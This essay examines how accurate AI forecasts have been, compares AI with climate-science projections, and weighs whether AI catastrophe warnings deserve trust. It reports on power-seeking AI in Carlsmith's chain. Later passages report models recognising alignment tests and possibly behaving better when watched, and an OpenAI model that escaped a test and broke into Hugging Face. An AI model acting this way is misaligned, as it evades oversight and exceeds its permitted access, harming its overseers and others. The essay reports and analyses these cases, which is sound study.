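Forecasts of how quickly people would use AI at work were more accurate. LEAP panellists typically expected AI to assist with 4% of US work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected little effect on total employment or economic output by now, and Todd reports that none has appeared.

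The experts may have expected too much of AI in the physical world. In late 2024 driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips, and the median LEAP expert forecast 7.3% for 2027. Mayland forecast 2.2% because he expected regulation and having to expand city by city to slow the companies. Waymo provided roughly 150,000 paid rides a week in late 2024 and about 500,000 in 2026, so if the rest of the market has stayed the same size, driverless cars now provide a little under 1% of trips. Reaching 7.3% in 2027 would take about an eightfold rise.

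The accuracy of Cotra's forecasts for 2026 also varies by area. In January, Cotra named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each easier task by December and about a 20% chance for each harder one. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI was well ahead of the forecasts in mathematics, with several systems achieving perfect scores at that year's Olympiad. Video and logistics were roughly on track, although there was no clear case of an AI organising even a child's birthday party. Overall, Cotra thought AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than forecast.

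Forecasters have done worst on politics and culture. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed the claims in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text-predicting programs would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents. He also got the size of the largest training run of 2024 roughly right. But he expected a larger surge of AI propaganda than occurred, and he wrongly expected the internet to split into separate ideological versions.

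The pattern continued in *AI 2027*, which a team of forecasters spent months preparing. Its technical predictions are roughly on track. But in its scenario, China brings its AI laboratories under central control by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. The AI Digest group also expected public worry about technology to grow about fivefold in 2025, but it did not double.

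Nardo argues that forecasters could predict AI's abilities by extending steady trends, even when the result sounded like science fiction. They have no such trend for predicting how American politicians will view AI's dangers, or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Revenue doesn't fit this explanation well, because many forecasters seem to have extended its past growth, and it then grew much faster.

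### Problems with the scorecards

How accurate AI forecasts appear depends largely on who chooses the questions. AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions, and only one of the five it has settled came true, the forecast that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Todd compares typical answers from large groups and finds that almost everyone was too cautious. Both findings can be right, because loud predictions come mostly from people who expect a lot from AI, and the median member of a panel expects less. Cotra acknowledges choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

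Kokotajlo, Lifland, Todd, Cotra and Steinhardt scored their own forecasts, Cotra with help from AI models. They publish their reasoning, and most report their mistakes in detail, but a forecaster who did very badly is less likely to write up the results.

Scoring forecasts early also biases the results. A forecast of the level AI will reach by December can prove too low in May, but nobody can show that it was too high until December. The same applies to forecasts of when something will happen. The superforecasters' 2.3% for a gold medal by 2025 looked bad as soon as AI won one, while a forecast that is too optimistic may take decades to fail. Todd's October 2026 article and Cotra's August scores both include forecasts for the end of the year, so they probably exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. The AI Digest survey and the Steinhardt contest avoided this problem because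 they compared every forecast with the result on a fixed date.

Few questions have been settled, 38 of 172 in the tournament and 5 of 11 in the Ledger, and many of those are linked. One advance in language models can decide a dozen benchmark questions together, so the surprises are less independent than they look. Benchmarks also measure less than their names suggest, because their tasks are tidier than real work.

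The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who were more accurate on the tournament's settled questions gave different estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, including catastrophe from AI. The correlations were all close to zero. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because the most and least accurate groups differed very little in accuracy and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Still, neither the people most worried about AI nor those least worried can yet cite a better record in the tournament.

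The next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

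## Can accurate forecasts of AI capability support forecasts of catastrophe?

Forecasters have scored predictions about test results, revenue and driverless taxis, but none of those outcomes is a catastrophe. An official who wants to know whether AI could kill millions of people has to reason from what AI systems can do to what would happen once companies built them and people used them. Climate policy needs similar reasoning, because policymakers can't tell from a good temperature projection alone how much harm the warming will do.

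### Two chains of inference

In climate science, the causal chain runs from emissions to forcing, to temperature, to damage. For AI, it runs from computing power and research to capability, then to deployment (what people let the systems do), and then to harm.

| Climate link | Evidence | AI link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions to forcing | Measured gas concentrations, and laboratory data on how gases absorb heat | Computing power and research to capability | Benchmark trends, with inputs that leading companies mostly keep secret |
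| Forcing to temperature | Thermometer records, and projections scored over five decades | Capability to deployment | Revenue, surveys of use, and cases such as radiology |
| Temperature to damage | Economic estimates that differ several-fold | Deployment to harm | Records of smaller incidents, and no catastrophe |

The early climate links depend on physics that doesn't change, since CO2 absorbs the same infrared light now as in 1979. The first AI link depends on *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as it gets more computing power and data. Researchers found this pattern by training many models of different sizes. It has lasted for years, but nobody has derived it from anything as basic as the physics of a gas.

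### Scoring AI forecasts with the inputs held fixed

Hausfather and colleagues could judge old climate models fairly because they compared warming per unit of forcing, which kept errors in the modellers' guesses about emissions from affecting the result. An equivalent test for AI would compare the capability a forecaster expected from a given amount of computing power with the capability it actually produced.

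At least one AI projection has the right form. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) converts growth in computing power ("compute") into growth in time horizons:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Suppose horizons and computing power have both doubled twice a year. At that pace, a 30-hour horizon would reach 480 hours in two years. Under the rule, if computing power starts to double only once a year, the horizon would reach 120 hours instead. The paper takes its ratio of horizon growth to computing growth from OpenAI's record and applies it to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028.

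To score this projection later, someone would need to know how much computing power OpenAI actually used. Costa (2026) planned a forecast linking computing power to capability but found too little public data, and instead wrote an audit of the evidence, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. Of 62 AI systems, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight systems, whose files anyone can download, had a METR horizon.

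Even with full disclosure, forecasting would be difficult because companies also improve their algorithms and training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. A projection based only on computing power would have missed both improvements. Their experiment used less than a millionth of the computing power usually estimated for GPT-4, so the figures may not apply to the largest models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help a lot in large training runs but little in small ones.

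Researchers often multiply computing power by these efficiency gains to get *effective compute*, the closest thing AI has to forcing. But climate scientists can calculate forcing without using temperature measurements, whereas AI researchers usually infer efficiency from performance. If a model performs better than its computing power implies, they conclude that the algorithms improved. A projection tested against effective compute calculated this way would pass almost automatically. Patel and Han avoided this circularity by varying the recipe and the data separately, and frontier companies could run the same experiment at a larger scale.

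### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI released data on part of the first link. Companies train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. In *reinforcement learning*, it practises tasks and developers reward successful attempts.

*Pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts the next token after the first stage of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". Researchers take the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like", compute its negative natural logarithm, and average the results over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69.

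In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

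Scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. If each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 10%, a loss of 1.00 falls by 0.10, then by 0.09, then by 0.081. Anyone who extended the earlier trend at the start of 2026, or lowered it to allow for diminishing returns, would have greatly underestimated progress.

How much this should reduce trust in extrapolation depends on why the loss fell. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter offers a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the inputs jumped, much as emissions might exceed the level assumed in a climate forecast whose physics is sound. The scaling laws may still hold, and progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

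The faster rate could instead continue, especially if AI is starting to speed up the research. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help to distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI has published only the dates.

The curve may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which can make losses hard to compare. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape, and the 2024 token change could distort the flat part of the curve more easily than the drop two years later.

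Data from Anthropic also support this, though less strongly. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that in METR's view the loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. It also reports that METR's estimate of OpenAI's speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how the researchers fit the trend.

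### Loss and capability

According to Techkoll, two indices that combine many benchmarks, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching acceleration in 2026. The opposite mismatch had occurred earlier. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up when companies began to build models that reason at length before answering.

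Benchmarks therefore showed an acceleration that did not appear in loss, and the acceleration in loss has not yet appeared in the benchmark indices. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives part of the reason in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss a good guide to a model's strength after pretraining, but it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. METR researchers have also hypothesized that some models make better use of long answers, which can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss.

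A forecaster who extended the existing trend would have been too slow both times. That justifies putting wide ranges around any date for future capabilities and allowing for a slowdown if 2026 was a one-off. The trends are still worth using, since METR's time horizons and most benchmark scores kept rising throughout.

People also can't tell from a model's loss which abilities to expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for two decades, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70. A climate scientist who knows how much forcing will rise can estimate the warming, with a margin of error, but no comparable formula converts a loss of 0.69 into a list of things the model can do.

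### What the benchmarks measure

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that leading models score close to full marks on most benchmarks within years or even months. They propose a statistical method for putting many benchmarks on one scale. Without such a method, a long-run trend depends on how a forecaster joins an old test to its replacement.

Costa examined one such join, between two versions of METR's time-horizon test, using seven models that METR had scored on both. Gaps between models were about 20% wider on the newer version, on a logarithmic scale, so four doublings on the old version became 4.8 on the new one. A forecaster who switched versions partway through would see progress appear to speed up even if it hadn't. Because the comparison used only seven models, the true increase in the gaps could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

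Errors in METR's work could also affect most of the evidence. Costa found that 73% of the quantitative results in the audit came from METR. The share is that high partly because Costa chose many of the records to relate computing power to capability. But few other organisations have measured the length of tasks over several years, so outsiders have little to compare METR's results with.

METR's trend is more robust than its individual measurements. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, for example, an error that large shifts the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by only about five months.

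High benchmark scores can exaggerate how useful a system is. In March 2026, METR reported in its informal *Notes* series that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Even an exact forecast of the score could therefore mislead an employer about how much work AI could take over.

### The spread of catastrophe estimates

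Forecasts of AGI bear more directly on catastrophe than benchmark forecasts do, but the dates in current forecasts have not arrived, so nobody can check their accuracy yet. Sarma and colleagues point out that people also define AGI differently. Some mean a technical ability, others its use across the economy, and others a transformed society. In surveys of AI researchers only a year apart, the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test the main forecasting models as climate scientists test theirs, by challenging the assumptions and comparing projections with outcomes.

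Forecasts of catastrophe have the same problems, and extinction forecasts have the further problem that nobody would be left to score them if they came true. The table gives median estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and from the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| Who | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
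| AI experts in the tournament | Same | 12% |
| Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Same | 3% |
| AI researchers in the survey | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |

Individual estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity differ far more than the Charney group's high and low estimates of warming from doubled CO2, which differed by a factor of three. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has put the chance below 0.01%, while Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, has put it above 99%.

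Better forecasts of AI capability might not bring people's estimates of catastrophe much closer together. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to spend eight weeks trying to understand their disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important areas by 2100. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, more than 150 times the sceptics' 0.12%. We also can't use past accuracy to decide which group to believe, because the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament found almost no link between short-range accuracy and estimates of catastrophe.

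### Does capability carry over to harm?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the links explicit in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build AI agents that can plan and can outperform people at the tasks that bring power: 65%
- People have strong incentives to build them: 80%
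- It is much harder to build agents that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look worth using: 40%
- Some of these agents do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage: 65%
- The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power: 40%
- That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95%

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe. Only the first is a forecast of capability. If AI progress had made that step certain and the other probabilities had stayed the same, the total would rise to about 8%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

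However, a capability forecast could also change the third and fourth numbers, because engineers would have less time to make powerful agents safe if they arrived in 2030 instead of 2060. A chain like this covers only one route to disaster and leaves out people who deliberately use AI to do harm.

For deliberate misuse, capability is a more direct guide to danger. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that useful and harmful abilities come from the same source. A system that writes better code might also write code to copy itself, and one that understands people's preferences might manipulate them. A hacking benchmark measures the dangerous skill itself. Slow adoption by hospitals and businesses gives little protection against misuse, because a single group with access could cause the harm.

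Sceptics reply that a dangerous skill has rarely been enough to cause a catastrophe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, money and a purpose-built factory, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than 20 people. The cult struggled to make pure sarin in quantity and to spread it. Grey and Segerie think AI could remove such bottlenecks by letting one motivated person do what used to require a team of experts. That depends on what limits attackers, because AI can supply missing knowledge but helps less with getting materials or handling them safely. Defenders can also use the same systems, for example to find and repair software flaws before anyone exploits them.

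The case that AI might turn on people depends less on what systems can do than on how they behave when they could get away with it. The usual argument is that almost any long-term goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Critics answer that developers train systems to be helpful and can correct bad behaviour as they find it. Behavioural tests could in principle settle this, but they are becoming less reliable. METR's *Notes* summarise a November 2026 study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, in which AI investigators explored 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models could increasingly distinguish the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because the alignment tests looked fake. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, a problem climate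 scientists don't have because measuring the atmosphere doesn't change its temperature.

### Climate damage is uncertain too

Climate forecasts also become much less certain at the last step, from warming to economic damage. Nordhaus's 2016 model put the damage from 3°C of warming at about 2% of global output. In 2017 the economists Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner reviewed published estimates and put it at 7 to 8%, before allowing for catastrophes. A 2024 paper in *Nature* projected that climate change would cut global income by 19% within about 25 years. It was retracted in December 2025, after other economists showed that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, had greatly inflated its projections of later losses.

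Governments adopted the Paris Agreement before economists agreed on exactly how much damage each degree of warming will do. The agreement sets its goal in degrees, which scientists can measure. Economists can also study thousands of past heatwaves, droughts and failed harvests, so they mostly disagree about how to extend those results to a hotter world.

Researchers who study AI catastrophe have not agreed on a smaller version of it from which to extrapolate. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, including car crashes and biased hiring software. Those incidents are useful evidence about crashes and hiring, but a longer list of them would provide little evidence about whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

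## Should past hype lower confidence in today's AI warnings?

Since there are no past AI catastrophes to count, people often judge today's warnings by what became of earlier ones. They did so often in the autumn of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could escape human control and wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Days later David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, said "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

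### Why sceptics expect the alarm to fade

Many critics compare the new warnings to old scares. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, cites a 1014 sermon in which the Archbishop of York said the world was "nearing the end". deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, mocks people waiting for an "AI rapture". The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, points out that the most likely year in *AI 2027* was only about six weeks away when he was writing.

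People who mock AI warnings have a serious argument. Researchers have oversold AI since the 1950s, with examples including Herbert Simon's chess forecast and Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists. Frightening claims also spread whether or not they are true. Ball (2026) complains in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that predictions of doom or utopia always get more clicks than accounts of AI as a useful tool, and that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at 10%. If people would sound the alarm even when AI was safe, their alarm is weak evidence of danger. Human extinction would also be unprecedented, so asking for strong evidence is reasonable.

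Some sceptics' arguments don't depend on past hype. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some changes, can handle the threats from AI, and that governments should regulate its uses in each sector instead of treating it as one technology. He could be right even if the danger is large. The Covid comparison in his title is a poor example of a fear that came to nothing, because COVID-19 killed millions of people. It better fits his subtitle's claim that rushed regulation is bad regulation.

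Pinker's date is also a weaker test than it seems. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. If 2027 passes quietly, that will show the scenario's timetable was wrong, but not what an AI like the one it describes would do.

### A list of failures is a chosen sample

In a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered what he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument, that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and AI will therefore be safe too. He replied that people also worried too little about tobacco, lead in petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and the tensions that led to the First World War. Since anyone can pick examples from either list, a sceptic who draws a conclusion about AI from them would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has.

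An example's value as evidence depends on how it was chosen. Suppose two armies can be compared in a hundred ways, and a supporter of one side reports that it has better tanks. A listener learns only that this army is ahead in at least one way, which was likely anyway. The comparison would be slightly better evidence if the supporter had picked it at random. The coffee example has the same weakness, because it was not picked at random from the history of fears.

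Alexander admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This shows that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, but they were right about perpetual motion machines.

The coffee example is not a clear false alarm. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did use them to organise the Glorious and French Revolutions.

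Alexander has a stake in this dispute. He helped write *AI 2027*, and Pinker reports that he has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. His point about samples still holds, but the coffee comparison is easy to rebut. Ball's complaint is about people in the AI industry, and a group's record is relevant to its next forecast, just as condemning forty sound dams would count against an engineer's next warning. That record is mixed. Company leaders were far too early about driverless cars but only slightly early about most AI progress since 2025.

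The track record of hype's critics matters too. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made an optimistic forecast about AI in mathematics, which the psychologist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". By October 2026, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. This is a single, selected example, and judging all critics by it would be as unfair as judging all warnings by the one about coffee.

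### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a warning should change someone's mind:

odds after the warning = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Imagine 1,000 new technologies, of which 100 are dangerous. Someone who knew nothing else about one of them would put its chance of being dangerous at 10%. Now suppose a group of experts warns about 90% of the dangerous technologies and 60% of the safe ones, so a warning is 1.5 times as likely for a dangerous technology as for a safe one. The experts issue 90 correct warnings and 540 false ones, so about 14% of their warnings are correct.

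The table shows what happens with other warners, all starting from 10%. The rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI.

| Who warns | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful group | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| Easily alarmed group | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Group that always warns | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
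| Group that is usually wrong | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 5% |

A warning from the easily alarmed group will probably come to nothing, as the sceptic says, since six out of seven do. But the chance of danger is still more than 40% higher than it was before the warning, which may be enough to justify action.

If a group warns about every technology, its warning leaves the chance of danger at 10%. Like a smoke alarm that never stops ringing, it is not evidence of either danger or safety. A warning is a reason to feel safer only if the people giving it warn more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones, as in the last row. A long list of failed warnings cannot show that they do. It doesn't even give the rate of false alarms, because it leaves out the safe technologies that nobody warned about.

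The number of people who warn matters only if they reached their views separately. If ten members of the easily alarmed group investigated independently and all warned, the chance of danger would rise above 85%. If nine of them were repeating the tenth, the chance would stay at 14%. Staff at AI companies talk to one another and read many of the same essays, so a thousand signatures are far weaker evidence than a thousand separate investigations.

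Measurements of what AI can do are separate evidence, because people can check them without trusting whoever is sounding the alarm. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. If such a result is twice as likely when AI is dangerous as when it isn't, it raises a 10% chance that AI is dangerous to 18%, however many predictions have failed since 1957.

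People can still disagree about the ratio. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI model that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames poor security. The engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and they could have shut it down if they had been paying attention. If she is right, the break-in would have been about as likely whether or not AI is hard to control. But poor security explains how the model got out better than why it then attacked another company's systems. To settle the ratio, each side would have to estimate how likely the break-in was if the other side is right.

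### Which past cases count?

The 10% in these examples is also made up. In practice, people take their starting figure from a *reference class*, a group of past cases they think resemble the new one. The answer depends heavily on which group they choose.

| Reference class | Record | What it suggests about AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecasts before 2020 | Mostly too early, including all four by Simon and Newell | Powerful AI will come later than people say | Forecasts of ability, not harm |
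| AI forecasts since 2020 | Mostly too cautious about abilities | Powerful AI will come sooner than people say | Few years, and closely linked results |
| Transformative technologies | None has killed a tenth of humanity | Catastrophe is unlikely | No earlier technology could plan for itself |
| Public alarms about technology, 1948–1971 | 18 of 31 were valid | Some real danger is more likely than not | Mostly harms far smaller than a catastrophe |
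| Prophecies of the end of the world | All failed | Extinction won't happen | Little or no evidence behind them |

A group of technologies with no catastrophes among them doesn't imply that the next one has zero chance of causing one. Laplace's rule of succession, one way to estimate that chance, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If a historian lists 20 transformative technologies, such as steam power and electricity, the rule gives (0 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2), or about 4.5%. If the historian splits the same technologies into 50 narrower ones, it gives 1.9%. The choice of harm matters even more. Cars and coal have each killed millions of people, so the question of whether AI could kill a million has several precedents.

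The record of failed doomsday prophecies is weaker evidence against today's warnings than it looks, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to consult the record. Robbins's example is also flawed. The world did not end in 1014, but by then a Viking army had burned Oxford and the king had fled to Normandy, so a listener who dismissed the sermon as panic would have missed a real disaster in England.

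Mazur's 18 out of 31 is the share of publicised warnings that proved valid. Unlike the 10%, it already reflects the warning, so multiplying it by a likelihood ratio for the same warning would count the warning twice. Going by the clues Mazur found, the publicity around Coxon's resignation should neither raise nor lower confidence in the claims, but the research behind them matters a lot.

Past alarms suggest that AI probably poses some real danger, which is compatible with past technologies suggesting that the danger will probably be much smaller than extinction. A starting estimate of a few per cent for the chance of catastrophe seems defensible on this history, as does one somewhat higher or lower. Alexander thinks there is so much direct evidence about whether something is dangerous that one more historical case should hardly matter. That is truer of AI's abilities than of whether those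 abilities will lead to catastrophe, where direct evidence is so thin that people will keep relying on analogies.

### Why would a company warn about its own product?

Exxon played down a risk that its own scientists had projected, while AI companies warn about the product they sell. People usually give more weight to a statement that hurts the speaker, so how much weight these warnings deserve depends largely on whether they hurt the companies.

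Richard Seymour argues that AI warnings help sell AI. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he uses the term "criti-hype", coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. By this logic, a machine that could kill everyone must be very powerful, and so worth heavy investment. The danger also gives its builders an excuse, since they can say that less careful people would otherwise build it first. Amodei (2026) makes a gentler version of that case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI. Ball, citing the policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, adds that talk of extinction can hide present harms such as fraud and deepfakes.

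Sacks suspects *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. In November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs and a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to help develop the next one. Sacks objected that large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones can't. His objection is sound if the rules apply to everyone, but Amodei aimed them at the companies building the most advanced models, so the burden on small firms would depend on which companies a law covered.

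The companies' political spending supports some of this suspicion. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, and compares the effort with those of the oil and drug industries. The donors' aims differed, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. But *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were spending to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out rivals would be unlikely to fund this, though it might if it hoped for a weaker national law instead. This spending is also hard to reconcile with the call by OpenAI's Sam Altman for shared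 limits on superintelligence.

In September, after Altman, Amodei and two other AI leaders had endorsed a slower pace, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This is a useful test because a company that only wanted publicity would avoid the losses from slowing down.

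Anthropic has since met it in part. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay as saying that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay is a real sacrifice, although outsiders can't check the original schedule. OpenAI put off its stock market listing, and Altman said it had too much safety work to do. That is weaker evidence, because companies postpone listings for many reasons. VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after the September statements there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

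Exxon's case suggests another test, comparing what people say inside a company with what it says in public. If AI companies' public warnings were only marketing, staff should be calmer in private than their employers are in public. But according to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that the most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones. This evidence is far weaker than the Exxon documents, because it consists of journalists' accounts of what employees think.

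Some people who warn about AI also have little to gain from selling it. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, and Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan is hard to see as an advertisement. University researchers wrote much of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project sells no models and wants AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by many years of slower development (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. If commercial interest is distorting his view, it may be making his warnings too mild.

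Employees have also asked for slower development, or at least for the means to achieve it. In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It says each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. This is the same collective action problem that delayed climate policy, and it answers critics who ask why anyone who believed these warnings would keep building AI. Signing committed people to little, since the statement didn't ask for an immediate pause, and a freeze across the industry could protect the companies already in front. But many signatories presumably own shares that would lose value in a real slowdown.

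Ball and Seymour both accept that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. Seymour's better objection is that language models have no more goals than a thermostat does, so they could not decide to get rid of anyone. The usual reply is that a system trained to act as if it had a goal could do the same damage. This dispute is about how AI works, so examining anyone's motives cannot settle it.

Sincere people can also be too easily alarmed. People who already feared AI were more likely to seek jobs at a company founded to make it safe, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than agreement among people hired at random. Warnings from people who changed their minds are more informative, because those people would once have stayed quiet. Stephanie Chan, who signed the July statement after a decade in the field, wrote that the pace of progress had repeatedly surprised her, even as she updated her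 predictions. That pace is evidence of danger only if people can't keep up with it.

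## Does AI's speed make warnings easier or harder to act on?

Climate scientists warned about harms that would build up over decades, and governments let much of that time pass. Many warnings about AI concern the next few years. The shorter timescale removes some of the reasons people had for putting off climate policy, but it leaves less time to check whether a warning is sound, agree on a response and pass a law.

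### What a short timescale makes easier

Discount rates hardly matter for harms only a few years away, since even Nordhaus's rate reduces the present value of a loss five years from now by less than a quarter. An official who accepts that AI could cause a disaster by 2031 can't use a discount rate to justify ignoring it.

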